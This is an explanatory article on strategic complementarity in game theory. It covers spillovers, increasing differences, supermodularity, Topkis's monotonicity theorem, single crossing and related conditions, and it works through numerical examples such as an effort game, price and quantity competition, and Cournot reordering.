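# Strategic complementarity: when games with spillovers have several equilibria and how those equilibria compare

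## What is strategic complementarity, and how does it differ from a spillover?

Strategic complementarity is a property of games in which a player wants to do more of something when the other players do more of it. In game theory, a game is any situation in which several players each choose an action and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. Many economic situations have this property, at least in some models. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, list firms that raise prices when rivals raise theirs, depositors who withdraw money from a bank because others are doing so, and manufacturers who adopt an interface standard once enough others have. Such games can have several outcomes in which no player would want to change their action alone. Much of the theory concerns how these outcomes are ordered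 from lowest to highest, and whether all the players would prefer the same one.

### Players, actions and best responses

Suppose two players, Row and Column, work on a joint task, and each chooses low or high effort. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Each cell in the table below gives Row's payoff and then Column's. The numbers are a case of the coordination game in Neary (2026), *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, where players get a positive payoff if their actions match and zero if they don't.

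| | Column: low | Column: high |
|---|---|---|
| Row: low | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0 |
| Row: high | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Column picks low, Row gets 0.4 from low and 0 from high, so Row's best response is low. If Column picks high, Row gets 0 from low and 0.6 from high, so Row's best response is high. Column's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

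An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to the others'. (This is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that no player chooses at random.) This game has two equilibria, one where both players pick low and one where both pick high. If Row picks low and Column picks high, each gets 0 and either would gain by switching alone, so that combination is not an equilibrium.

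### Payoffs and incentives

A spillover is an effect of one player's action on another player's payoff, positive if it helps and negative if it harms. When Column moves from low to high, Row's payoff falls from 0.4 to 0 if Row stays at low and rises from 0 to 0.6 if Row stays at high, so the sign of the spillover depends on Row's action.

Column's extra effort also changes what Row gains by switching from low to high. The switch lowers Row's payoff by 0.4 if Column plays low but raises it by 0.6 if Column plays high, so Row's best response goes from low to high. This is strategic complementarity, in which a player's best response rises when others raise their actions. Under strategic substitutability, the best response falls.

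CORE Econ's textbook unit *Public good games and cooperation* gives a plain example of a spillover. Many farmers in south-east Asia rely on shared irrigation that needs constant upkeep, and a farmer who contributes nothing still benefits when the others contribute. The spillover is therefore positive, but the example doesn't show whether the others' contributions increase or reduce the farmer's own incentive to contribute.

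Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, express the distinction using V(eᵢ, e), the payoff of a player who chooses eᵢ while everyone else chooses e.

- V₂ is the rate at which the payoff changes when everyone else does slightly more and the player does nothing. Positive spillovers mean V₂ > 0.
- V₁ is the player's marginal payoff, the gain from doing slightly more oneself.
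- V₁₂ is the rate at which that marginal payoff changes as the others do more. Cooper and John's condition for strategic complementarity is V₁₂ > 0.

When V₁₂ > 0, a player's best response rises as the others raise e. At a best response strictly inside the range, V₁ = 0, because otherwise the player could do better by moving a little. If the others raise e, V₁ becomes positive, so the player gains by raising eᵢ until V₁ is back at zero. Cooper and John assume V₁₁ < 0, meaning that the marginal payoff shrinks as the player does more, so this point exists nearby. The best response moves by −V₁₂/V₁₁ for each unit that the others move.

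The two ideas are easy to confuse because their signs match in the standard models of competing firms. Potters and Suetens (2009) point out in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes* that prices are strategic complements with a positive spillover, while quantities are strategic substitutes with a negative one. Cooper and John's example of a shared production process shows that the signs can differ. Each player supplies effort, and everyone consumes an output that rises with everyone's effort, so the spillover is always positive. The others' effort may make a player's own effort more productive, which encourages effort. But it also raises the player's consumption, which makes extra output worth less and discourages effort. Efforts are strategic complements only if the first effect outweighs the second.

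### Four combinations

The two signs are separate, so there are four possible combinations. Heifetz (2012) sorts games the same way in *Cooperation and conflict, strategic complements and substitutes*, using "cooperation" for games in which every player always wants the others to do more and "conflict" for games in which every player always wants them to do less.

| | Strategic complements | Strategic substitutes |
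|---|---|---|
| Positive spillover | Price competition between similar products | Exploratory drilling on similar oil tracts |
| Negative spillover | Arms race | Quantity competition with linear demand |

*Naive Analytics Equilibrium* (Berman and Heller, 2020) gives an example of price competition between two firms with no costs. A firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells 20 − p + 0.8r units on average, so its profit is p(20 − p + 0.8r) and its profit-maximizing price is 10 + 0.4r. When the rival raises its price from 10 to 20, the firm's best price rises from 14 to 18 and its profit at that price rises from 196 to 324. The rival's price increase both benefits the firm and gives it a reason to charge more.

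Now suppose two firms sell the same product and choose quantities. If they put q and r units on the market, the price is 20 − q − r. The first firm's profit is q(20 − q − r), and its best quantity is 10 − r/2. If the second firm expands from 4 to 8 units, the first firm's best quantity falls from 8 to 6 and its profit falls from 64 to 36.

In Milgrom and Roberts's arms race, a country's benefit depends on its lead over the other country, and each increase in that lead is worth less than the one before. Suppose a lead of one weapon is worth 5, parity 0, and a deficit of one −7. If the rival has no weapons, a first weapon raises the country's benefit from 0 to 5, a gain of 5. If the rival has one, a first weapon raises it from −7 to 0, a gain of 7. The rival's weapon therefore harms the country and also makes arming more attractive to it.

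In the drilling game, which Milgrom and Roberts simplify from a model by Ken Hendricks and Dan Kovenock, two firms own similar tracts that may contain oil, and a firm that waits can see what the other finds. Suppose both tracts are worth 10 or both are worth 0, with even odds, and drilling costs 4. A firm that drills now expects to earn 5 − 4 = 1. If its rival drills, the firm does better to wait, because half the time it learns that there is oil and then drills for a profit of 6. Waiting is therefore worth 3 on average, or 2.7 after a 10% discount for the delay. If the rival does not drill, the simplified game ends and waiting earns 0, so the firm does better to drill. The rival's drilling never hurts the firm, but it makes the firm less willing to drill.

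Games with the same kind of action can belong in different cells. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, shows that quantity competition can give strategic complements if demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a one per cent price rise always reduces sales by the same percentage. Efforts in a team can be strategic complements or substitutes, depending on whether the members' skills complement or replace one another. All four labels also assume that "more" has an agreed meaning for each player.

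For a laboratory experiment, Potters and Suetens wrote four payoff functions, combining either strategic complements or substitutes with either positive or negative spillovers. Players choose actions from 0 to 28, and in all four games the only equilibrium has both players choosing 14. When the other player's action rises by 1, a player's best response rises by about 0.3 in the two games of complements and falls by about 0.3 in the two games of substitutes. The sign of the spillover does not affect these slopes.

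### The effort game

The same separation is visible in a single formula. In the effort game, each of several players picks an effort x between 0 and 1. Write m for the average effort of the others. The player's payoff is

x(t + 3m² − 2m³) − x²/2 + bm.

The term x²/2 is the cost of effort, which grows faster than effort does. The bracket is the return on each unit of effort. It has a private part t, zero or more, which does not depend on the others, and a part 3m² − 2m³, which rises from 0 when the others make no effort to 1 when they make as much as they can, slowly at both ends and fastest in the middle. The last term, bm, is a pure spillover, because the others' effort adds it to the player's payoff whatever the player does. In a workshop, a positive b could stand for a reputation that all the members share, and a negative b for noise.

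To find the best response, hold m fixed and see how the payoff changes with x. Its derivative is

t + 3m² − 2m³ − x.

This is positive when x is below t + 3m² − 2m³ and negative when x is above it. The best response is therefore t + 3m² − 2m³, or 1 if that value is more than 1, since the payoff is then still rising at x = 1. The best response never falls as m rises, because the derivative of 3m² − 2m³ is 6m(1 − m), which is never negative when m is between 0 and 1. So the effort game has strategic complementarity.

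The best response does not depend on b, because bm is the same whatever effort the player chooses. But b can have a very large effect on payoffs. The next table sets t = 0.1 and gives the best response to several values of m, then the payoff from playing it under three values of b.

| Others' average m | Best response | Payoff, b = 0 | Payoff, b = 2 | Payoff, b = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.38 |
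| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 1.18 | −0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 1.79 | −1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.60 | −1.40 |

An observer who saw only the efforts could not tell the three games apart. A player's payoff rises with the others' effort when b = 2 and falls when b = −2, but in both cases the player works harder whenever the others do.

Payoffs also rise with m when b = 0, even though the pure spillover is then switched off, because the whole spillover in this game is 6xm(1 − m) + b. The first term comes from the complementarity, since a player who is already putting in effort gains when the others make that effort more productive. Potters and Suetens note that complements and substitutes always involve some spillover, at least locally. The others' actions can change a player's gain from one action over another only if they affect that player's payoff. But a spillover need not involve complements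 or substitutes, as the term bm shows. In the effort game the first term is never more than 1.5, so b = −2 makes the spillover negative everywhere, while b = −1 makes it negative at some efforts and positive at others.

### Where the terms come from

In 1979 Donald Topkis introduced what economists now call supermodular games in a journal of control and optimisation. In these games each player's payoff has increasing differences in their own and others' actions, so the gain from moving to a higher action does not fall when the others raise theirs. If a player's action has several parts, such as a price and an advertising budget, raising one part must not reduce the gain from raising another. According to Milgrom and Roberts, Topkis showed that best responses in such games rise with the others' actions, and used this to prove that a largest and a smallest equilibrium exist.

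Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced the terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" in 1985, in their work on firms that compete in several markets at once. They found that the effect of a firm's move in one market on rivals' behaviour in another depends on whether aggressive play by the firm raises or lowers its rivals' marginal profits. Earlier work on keeping out new competitors had looked at potential entrants' total profits, and Bulow and colleagues reached different conclusions about investment because they looked at marginal profits. A firm's action has a spillover if it changes a rival's total profit, whereas complementarity means that aggressive play by one firm raises the rival's marginal profit from playing aggressively too.

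Cooper and John brought the term into macroeconomics three years later. Several economists had built models of economies stuck with too little activity. The models looked unrelated because one relied on the search for trading partners, another on imperfect information, and another on increasing returns. Cooper and John argued that the models shared two features, spillovers and strategic complementarity.

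Two papers from 1990 then brought Topkis's mathematics into wider use in economics. Vives (1990), in *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities*, showed that these games always have an equilibrium, even when payoffs lack the single-peaked shape that the usual existence proofs need, and that the equilibria have an order. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) showed that many well-known economic models belong to the class. But Vives (2005), in *Complementarities and Games*, wrote that the approach was still not fully part of researchers' standard toolbox, and Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, describe it as gradually becoming so.

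Some authors use "strategic complementarity" only for best responses that rise with other players' actions, while others, including Cooper and John, define it by the payoff condition that makes best responses rise.

Cooper and John were concerned that an economy could settle at a low level of activity although a better equilibrium was available. This requires more than one equilibrium, and one of them must be better than another for all the players. In the effort game, the number of equilibria depends on t and on the shape of 3m² − 2m³. It does not depend on b, because equilibria depend only on best responses, which b does not affect. But b matters a great deal when we compare the equilibria, since with a large enough negative b every player would rather the others did less.

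## How can you tell that a player's gain from acting rises with others' actions?

In the effort game, the best response is t + 3m² − 2m³, which rises with the others' average effort m. Most payoff functions don't give such a simple formula, or give one only under extra assumptions, so economists look for a property of the payoff itself that makes the best response rise. The usual one is increasing differences, which means that a player's gain from moving to a higher action rises with others' actions.

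### Increasing differences

In the joint task from the last section, Row's gain from switching from low to high rises from −0.4 to 0.6 when Column also switches, so Row's payoff has increasing differences.

In general, write u(x, y) for a player's payoff, where x is the player's own action and y is what another player does. The payoff has increasing differences if, whenever x′ is higher than x and y′ is higher than y,

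u(x′, y′) − u(x, y′) ≥ u(x′, y) − u(x, y).

The left side is the gain from moving up to x′ when the other player's action is high, and the right side is the gain from the same move when that action is low. Both gains may be negative, since going from −3 to −1 is still a rise. The variable y can also be a parameter, such as the private benefit t in the effort game.

With several other players, it is enough to check them one at a time, as Yildiz (2010) proves in his *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games*. If the gain never falls when any single player does more, it also doesn't fall when several do more, because their increases can be taken one after another and the gain doesn't fall at any step.

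Moving two terms across the inequality gives

u(x′, y′) + u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) + u(x, y′),

so the two matched combinations are worth at least as much in total as the two mismatched ones. In the joint task the totals are 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and 0 + 0 = 0.

### Actions with several parts

When a firm chooses a price and an advertising budget together, the parts of its own action can also reinforce or weaken each other. To handle this, take two actions z and w, each a list of numbers. Their join, z ∨ w, takes the larger number in each place, and their meet, z ∧ w, takes the smaller. The join of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (1, 1), and the meet is (0, 0). In general ordered sets, the join is the lowest point at or above both actions, and the meet is the highest point at or below both. An ordered set is a lattice if every two of its points have a join and a meet in the set.

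A function f on a lattice is supermodular if, for every z and w,

f(z ∨ w) + f(z ∧ w) ≥ f(z) + f(w).

For (1, 0) and (0, 1), supermodularity requires f(1, 1) + f(0, 0) to be at least f(1, 0) + f(0, 1), which is the matched-and-mismatched inequality. In an example from Yildiz, f is 3 at (1, 1), 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 at (0, 0), so f is supermodular because 3 + 0 is more than 1 + 1. When every part of an action is a number, supermodularity is the same as increasing differences between each pair of parts. When an action is a single number, the join and meet of two actions are the same two actions, so the two sides of the inequality are always equal and every function is supermodular. In the effort game, then, only the relation between a player's effort and the others' efforts needs checking.

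When a player's action has several parts, the condition on the player's own action matters because the player may drop one part even when every part becomes more valuable. Suppose a manager can run a night shift worth 2 or open a second site worth 1, and doing both adds a cost of 4. The manager runs only the night shift. Then demand grows, and the night shift becomes worth 3 and the second site 5. The second site alone is now worth 5, while both together are worth 3 + 5 − 4 = 4. Because the two activities are substitutes, the manager opens the second site and closes the night shift, even though the night shift is worth more than before.

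A constraint can have the same effect. A manager who must divide a budget of 1 between two activities can choose (1, 0) or (0, 1) but not their join (1, 1). The available actions don't form a lattice, because doing more of one activity can require doing less of the other.

### The cross-derivative test

Smooth payoffs have a quick test, which Milgrom and Roberts call Topkis's characterization theorem. If f has continuous second derivatives on a product of intervals, it is supermodular there exactly when ∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ is at least zero everywhere for each pair of different variables. The second derivative in any single variable can have any sign.

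With two variables, when y rises to y′, the gain from raising x to x′ changes by the integral of the cross-derivative over the rectangle between (x, y) and (x′, y′). If the cross-derivative is never negative, the gain never falls, so increasing differences holds. If the cross-derivative is negative at some point, then because it is continuous it is negative throughout a small rectangle around that point, and increasing differences fails there.

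In the effort game the derivative of the payoff in x is t + 3m² − 2m³ − x, and differentiating again gives

- 6m(1 − m) with respect to m,
- 1 with respect to t,
- 0 with respect to b.

The cross-derivative of a player's payoff with respect to their own effort and the others' average effort, m, is 6m(1 − m). This is never negative when m is between 0 and 1, so the payoff has increasing differences in own and others' efforts. With five players, each other player's effort has a weight of one quarter in m, so the cross-derivative with respect to own effort and one other player's effort is 6m(1 − m)/4.

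Let t = 0.1 and suppose a player considers raising effort from 0.2 to 0.6. The gain from doing so rises with the others' average effort, from about −0.08 when they average 0.2 to 0.08 when they average 0.5 and 0.19 when they average 0.7.

The cost of effort, x²/2, drops out of the cross-derivative because it depends only on the player's own effort. The payoff would still have increasing differences with any other cost of the player's own effort, even one that falls over some range or jumps. In Milgrom and Roberts's arms race model, for example, the cost of weapons can be any smooth function.

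### From gains to best responses

Topkis's monotonicity theorem connects increasing differences to behaviour. If a player's action x is a single number chosen from a set that doesn't depend on y, and u(x, y) has increasing differences, then neither the player's largest best response nor the smallest falls when y rises.

To prove it, let x be a best response to y, and let x′ be a best response to a higher y′. If x′ is at least as high as x, there is nothing to show. Suppose instead that x is higher than x′.

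1. Since x is best against y, the gain from choosing x instead of x′ is at least zero when the others play y.
2. By increasing differences, this gain is at least as large when they play y′, so it is still at least zero.
3. Since x′ is best against y′, the gain there can't be more than zero. It is therefore exactly zero, and so is the gain at y.

So x and x′ tie at both y and y′, and each is a best response to both. A best response can fall only when the player is indifferent, and even then the higher action is still a best response. The largest best response therefore can't fall, and by a similar argument, neither can the smallest.

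The proof assumes that a best response exists, but it does not require derivatives, continuity or any assumption about the shape of costs. If the action has several parts, the same argument works with joins and meets, provided that the payoff is also supermodular in the player's own action.

### When there are several best responses

Ties matter when actions come in steps. Suppose players in the effort game can choose only 0, ½ or 1, and let t = 0.25. The return on effort is r = 0.25 + 3m² − 2m³. Without the bm term, the three efforts give payoffs of 0, r/2 − 1/8 and r − 1/2.

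| Others' average m | Best responses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and ½ |
| Between 0 and ½ | ½ |
| ½ | ½ and 1 |
| Above ½ | 1 |

The best responses are now sets, so Topkis's theorem needs a way to rank sets, and it uses the strong set order. A set B is higher than a set A in this order if, for every a in A and every b in B, the larger of the two is in B and the smaller is in A. For example, {½, 1} is higher than {0, ½}. But {½} is not higher than {0, 1}, because the larger of ½ and 1 is 1, which isn't in {½}.

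The proof above established this property by showing that whenever a best response to y was higher than a best response to y′, each was a best response to both y and y′. If both sets have a largest and a smallest member, the strong set order implies that the largest and the smallest each rise or stay the same as others' actions increase.

A player who breaks ties arbitrarily could still switch from a higher action to a lower one when others' actions rise. This can't happen if the gain strictly rises with y, because a gain of zero at y would be positive at y′, so x′ couldn't be a best response there. In the effort game, 3m² − 2m³ strictly rises as m goes from 0 to 1, so every best response to a higher m is at least as high as every best response to a lower m.

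### The implicit-function method

The older way to find how a choice responds is to differentiate the condition for a maximum. According to Li's lecture slides, also called *Monotone Comparative Statics*, the payoff must be twice continuously differentiable and strictly concave in x, so that each extra unit of the action adds less to the payoff than the one before. The best action must also lie strictly inside the range of possible actions. The slope of the best response is then −uₓᵧ/uₓₓ, which is the same formula as Cooper and John's −V₁₂/V₁₁ and has the same sign as uₓᵧ.

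In the effort game uₓₓ = −1, so the slope of the best response is 6m(1 − m). At m = 0.5 the slope is 1.5, so a small increase in the others' average raises the best response by 1.5 times as much. Topkis's theorem gives only the direction of this change.

However, the formula is wrong wherever its assumptions fail. With t = 0.1, the best response reaches its limit of 1 when m is about 0.80. At m = 0.9 the formula gives a slope of 0.54, but the best response stays at 1. Or suppose that any positive effort carries a fixed cost of 0.08. A player who works chooses effort r and earns r²/2 − 0.08, which is positive only if r is above 0.4. The best response therefore jumps from 0 to 0.4 as m passes about 0.36. It has no slope there, but Topkis's theorem still applies because the fixed cost depends only on the player's own effort.

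### When only the sign of the gain matters

Whether a payoff function has increasing differences depends on the numbers used to measure payoffs. In Yildiz's example, the square root of f is about 1.73 at (1, 1), 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 at (0, 0). Since 1.73 + 0 is less than 1 + 1, the square root isn't supermodular, even though f is. But taking the square root preserves the ranking of outcomes, so a player who is certain of the outcomes would make the same choices.

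*Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) gives a condition that depends only on how a player ranks actions. A payoff satisfies single crossing if, for every lower action x and higher action x′, a gain from moving from x to x′ that is at least zero stays at least zero when others' actions y rise, and a positive gain stays positive. As y rises, the gain can therefore change from negative to positive but never back.

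Suppose a player's gain from a higher action is 2 when the others do little and 1 when they do a lot. The gain falls as the others do more, so increasing differences fails. Single crossing still holds because the gain is positive in both cases. If the gain fell from 2 to −1 instead, both conditions would fail.

The proof of Topkis's theorem works almost unchanged under single crossing. Let x be a best response to y and x′ a best response to y′. The gain from switching from x′ to x is at least zero against y, so by single crossing it is at least zero against y′, and x is also a best response to y′. If x′ weren't also a best response to y, the gain would be positive against y and hence against y′, which contradicts x′ being a best response to y′.

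For actions with several parts, Milgrom and Shannon replace supermodularity with quasi-supermodularity. If f(z) is at least f(z ∧ w), then f(z ∨ w) must be at least f(w), and if the first inequality is strict, the second must be too. This means that if raising some parts of the action benefits the player when the other parts are low, it must also do so when the other parts are high. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, explain that single crossing makes the direct effect of a change push each part of the action up, while quasi-supermodularity makes the parts reinforce rather than offset one another.

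Milgrom and Shannon's conditions are also necessary when the set of available actions can vary. Suppose single crossing fails for two actions, so that switching from the lower to the higher gains the player 2 when y is low but loses 1 when y is high. If only those two actions were available, the player would choose the higher one against a low y and the lower one against a high y. Single crossing must therefore hold if the best response is to rise with y for every set of available actions. Similarly, quasi-supermodularity must hold if the best choices are always to rise when the available set moves up in the strong set order. In a game with one fixed set of actions, the best response can rise even if single crossing fails for some pair of actions, because those two actions may never be best responses.

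### What happens when gains are added

Adding two payoff functions with increasing differences preserves the property, because the sum of two gains that don't fall as others' actions rise can't fall either. Single crossing can be lost under addition, for example when a player must act before learning which of two equally likely states of the world is true and so averages the payoffs from both.

| Gain from the higher action | Others do little | Others do a lot |
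|---|---|---|
| In state A | 3 | 1 |
| In state B | −2 | −2 |
| Sum | 1 | −1 |

The higher action is always better in state A and always worse in state B, so the gain in each state satisfies single crossing. But the expected gain is half the sum of the two states' gains, which is 0.5 when the others do little and −0.5 when they do a lot. The player therefore takes the higher action only when the others do little, although the others' actions would not change the player's choice if the state were known.

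A tax can cause the same problem as uncertainty. If a player gains 2 from the higher action when others' actions are low and 1 when they are high, a tax of 1.5 on the higher action changes those gains to 0.5 and −0.5. A tax can't break increasing differences, because it reduces both gains by the same amount. Vives and Vravosinos list two further drawbacks of the weaker conditions. There is no derivative test for them, and they may not hold after partial maximization, in which the player first optimizes over some parts of the action and then considers the rest.

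*Aggregating the Single Crossing Property* (Quah and Strulovici, 2012) shows when single crossing survives addition. Its condition, signed-ratio monotonicity, concerns two states, one where the higher action brings a gain and one where it brings a loss. The loss divided by the gain must not rise as y rises. In the table this ratio rises from 2/3 to 2, so the condition fails. If the loss in state B when the others do a lot were 0.5 instead of 2, the ratio would fall from 2/3 to 1/2 and the condition would hold.

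Suppose acting brings a gain in state A and a loss in state B, and give the states weights of α and 1. The weighted sum is at least zero if and only if α is at least the ratio of loss to gain. If the ratio never rises, a weighted sum that is at least zero stays so. If the ratio does rise, setting α equal to its old value makes the weighted sum go from zero to negative. So every weighted sum of two single-crossing functions satisfies single crossing if and only if the pair has signed-ratio monotonicity. The result extends to any number of states, as long as the condition holds for each pair.

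Quah and Strulovici apply this to a firm that sets its output before it knows demand. If its total and marginal costs fall, the firm would produce more in any known state of demand. But a firm that cares about risk maximizes expected utility instead of expected profit, and utility usually doesn't have increasing differences just because profit does. They show that output still rises if the price is higher and falls by a smaller percentage as output grows in states with stronger demand, and if the firm becomes less averse to a given gamble as it gets richer.

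Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, connect the condition to attitudes to risk. One person is less risk-averse than another if, whenever the first prefers a sure outcome to a lottery, the second does too. Suppose a player's payoffs from a list of options depend on y. Comparisons between any sure option and any lottery over the others satisfy single crossing exactly when the player becomes more risk-averse, in this sense, as y rises. Risk aversion here concerns the options themselves, which need not be sums of money. The paper also restores a requirement missing from the 2012 statement for many states, that each state's gain must satisfy single crossing by itself.

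An alternative is to restrict the probabilities. *Strictly Speaking* (2026) takes a single-crossing function as given and studies which probability weights preserve single crossing. Quah and Strulovici show that single crossing is preserved if the gain rises with both y and the state, and a higher y makes higher states relatively more likely.

The difference between increasing differences and single crossing also matters in games of private information. In a monotone equilibrium, each player does more after receiving a higher private signal. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (2025) proves that increasing differences, together with supermodularity in own actions, ensures a monotone equilibrium that survives small mistakes by the other players. The paper also gives a game with two actions per player in which expected payoffs satisfy single crossing. That game has a monotone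 equilibrium, but none that survives such mistakes, because the equilibrium depends on two effects cancelling exactly.

### Taking logarithms

A payoff without increasing differences can sometimes acquire it through a change of scale. Milgrom and Roberts do this for price competition. A firm with unit cost c that charges p and sells D units earns (p − c)D. As long as this is positive, the price that maximizes profit also maximizes its logarithm,

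log(p − c) + log D.

The first term doesn't involve rivals' prices, so the cross-derivative depends only on log D. Log D has increasing differences when a firm's demand becomes no more elastic as rivals raise their prices, that is, when a one per cent price rise reduces the firm's sales by no larger a percentage than before.

Logit demand is a standard model in which each firm's market share depends on how its price compares with the others'. With two firms, the first firm's share is

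D = k₁e^(−λp) / (k₁e^(−λp) + k₂e^(−λr)),

where r is the rival's price, k₁ and k₂ measure how attractive the products are, and λ is positive and measures how sensitive buyers are to price. The calculation has two steps.

1. The derivative of log D with respect to p is −λ(1 − D).
2. When r rises, D rises at the rate λD(1 − D), so the cross-derivative is λ²D(1 − D).

This is positive at all prices, so log profit has increasing differences, and the firm's best price rises with its rival's.

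Profit itself need not have increasing differences. Suppose there are 1,000 buyers, no costs, equally attractive products and λ = 1. The first firm considers raising its price from 5 to 6.

| Rival's price | Profit at 5 | Profit at 6 | Change | Share of profit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 40 | −50 | 44.7% |
| 2 | 237 | 108 | −129 | 45.5% |

The loss grows from 50 to 129 when the rival raises its price, so increasing differences fails. But the firm keeps a larger percentage of its profit, and differences in logarithms reflect percentage changes, so the logarithm of profit does have increasing differences. Since taking logarithms preserves the order of profits, the original profit satisfies single crossing.

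Milgrom and Roberts show that taking logs of payoffs also works for linear demand, for demand with a constant elasticity of substitution, and for some more flexible forms. In the logit case, they use the logged payoffs to prove that the equilibrium is unique as well. Yildiz takes logs in the problems of a monopolist and a bidder. For the monopolist, the cross-derivative of log(p − c) in price p and unit cost c is 1/(p − c)², which is positive, so the best price rises with unit cost for any demand function. If a bid of p wins with probability F(p) and winning is worth U(p, t) to a bidder of type t, the bidder maximizes log U + log F. If log U has increasing differences, higher types bid at least as much, whatever F is.

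When log profit has increasing differences, the log of expected profit generally need not, but there is an important exception. Suppose the rival's price is uncertain and its probability distribution depends on a signal θ. If log profit has increasing differences in the two prices, and the log probability of the rival's price has increasing differences in that price and θ, then the log of expected profit has increasing differences in the firm's price and θ. Quah and Strulovici derive this known result from their own theorem.

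Some games fail these tests but still have rising best responses. Vives and Vravosinos mention firms that each sell several products under logit demand. Each firm's best prices rise with its rivals' prices, although its profit is neither supermodular nor log-supermodular in its own prices.

### Weaker conditions and recent work

Single crossing applies to every pair of actions, including pairs that no sensible player would choose between. The interval dominance order, which Quah and Strulovici (2009) introduce in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, drops some of these pairs. It imposes the single-crossing requirement on a lower action x and a higher action x′ only if, at the lower y, x′ is at least as good as every action between them.

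A firm that chooses its capacity before it knows demand illustrates why a condition weaker than single crossing is needed. Suppose the product sells for 1 and each unit of capacity costs 0.2. In a weak market the firm can sell 10 units at a production cost of 0.3 each, and in a strong market it can sell 20 at a cost of 0.7 each. The best capacity is 10 in the weak market and 20 in the strong one. But raising capacity from 1 to 30 increases profit by 0.5 in the weak market and reduces it by 0.1 in the strong one, so single crossing fails. Interval dominance places no requirement on this pair, because in the weak market a capacity of 10, which lies between them, is more profitable than 30.

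When an action x is a single number, interval dominance ensures that the best choices rise with y, in the strong set order, for every interval of available actions. Under a mild condition that maxima exist, it is also necessary for this. Interval dominance holds if the slope of the payoff in x at the higher y is at least α(x) times the slope at the lower y, where α is positive and never falls as x rises. Quah and Strulovici use this test to show that a more patient person stops a project later. Lowering the discount rate from δ to δ′ multiplies the slope at time x by e^((δ − δ′)x), which rises with x. The project's income can switch between positive and negative any number of times, so the payoff can have many peaks.

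Amir and Rietzke relax the quasi-supermodularity requirement for comparisons between just two situations. Suppose a firm chooses output and research spending under either a tax on its emissions, which depend on output, or a research subsidy. The firm's payoff need not be quasi-supermodular under either policy. Its profit with no policy lies between the two payoffs in the single-crossing order, because the tax only discourages output and the subsidy only encourages research. If that profit is quasi-supermodular, the firm's best output and research spending are both at least as high under the subsidy as under the tax.

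Che, Kim and Kojima (2019, revised March 2026), in *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, drop the requirement that a player's choices form a lattice. Their main example is a player who can randomize. One lottery is higher than another if it moves probability towards higher actions. Suppose an action has two parts, each 0 or 1. Lottery A gives even odds of (0, 0) and (1, 1), and lottery B gives even odds of (1, 0) and (0, 1). A lottery with even odds of (0, 0) and (1, 0) is below both A and B, and so is one with even odds of (0, 0) and (0, 1). Neither of these lower lotteries is higher than the other, and no lottery above either of them is still below both A and B. A and B therefore have no meet, so the lotteries do not form a lattice.

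Che and colleagues require such highest lower bounds and lowest upper bounds to exist, but not to be unique, and prove a version of Milgrom and Shannon's theorem under this weaker requirement. For randomized choices, they also replace the strong set order with the weak set order. A set B is higher than A in the weak set order if every member of A has a member of B at least as high, and every member of B has a member of A at least as low. The set {1, 3} is higher than {0, 2} in the weak set order but not in the strong one, which would require the larger of 2 and 1 to be in {1, 3}. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) argues that the weak order is more natural, and attributes the popularity of the strong order to the clean necessity results it allows.

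Che and colleagues' most useful result for games concerns a player whose opponents randomize. If the player's payoff has increasing differences and is supermodular in the player's own action, then, under mild continuity and boundedness conditions, the player's largest and smallest best responses involve no randomizing. Both rise or stay the same when the opponents shift probability towards higher actions. Increasing differences can't simply be replaced by single crossing, because the player has to average the gains over the opponents' possible actions.

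## Does complementarity depend on how the actions are ordered?

Strategic complementarity is defined in terms of higher and lower actions, so applying it requires choosing an order. Measuring rest instead of effort would leave the payoffs unchanged, so the order is a choice even when it seems obvious, as it does with effort or prices. A game that lacks complementarity in one order may have it in another, and economists reorder actions to apply the theory to more games.

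### Reversing one firm's order

In a Cournot duopoly, two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make, here up to 9 units. If they make q₁ and q₂ units, the price is 10 − q₁ − q₂, and each unit costs 1. Firm 1's profit is q₁(9 − q₁ − q₂), so its best output is (9 − q₂)/2, and firm 2's is (9 − q₁)/2. Each firm's best output falls as the other's rises, so outputs are strategic substitutes. In the only equilibrium, each firm makes 3 units.

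We can instead describe firm 2's action as the output it holds back, w = 9 − q₂. Firm 2 has the same options as before, but holding back more now counts as a higher action.

- Firm 1's profit becomes q₁(w − q₁), and its best output is w/2.
- Firm 2's profit becomes (9 − w)(w − q₁), and its best w is (9 + q₁)/2.

Each firm's best response now rises with the other's action, and the cross-derivative of each firm's profit is 1 instead of −1. The equilibrium is q₁ = 3 and w = 6, so each firm still produces 3 units. According to Milgrom and Roberts, Vives showed that this reordering works for any continuous cost functions, as long as one firm's extra output lowers the other's marginal revenue. They reorder the oil-drilling game in the same way, treating more frequent drilling as the higher action for one firm and the lower action for the other.

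The reversal also gives the spillovers opposite signs. Firm 1 gains when firm 2 holds back more output, while firm 2 still loses when firm 1 makes more. If such a game has several equilibria, the firms disagree about which is best.

Reversing the order of every player's actions at once, by contrast, preserves complementarity. In the effort game, suppose each player chooses rest, 1 − x, and let n be the others' average rest. Since m = 1 − n, the term 3m² − 2m³ equals 1 − (3n² − 2n³), and the best amount of rest is 3n² − 2n³ − t, or 0 if that is negative. This rises with n, as complementarity requires. However, the equilibrium with the most effort is now the lowest one, and a positive b gives a negative pure spillover.

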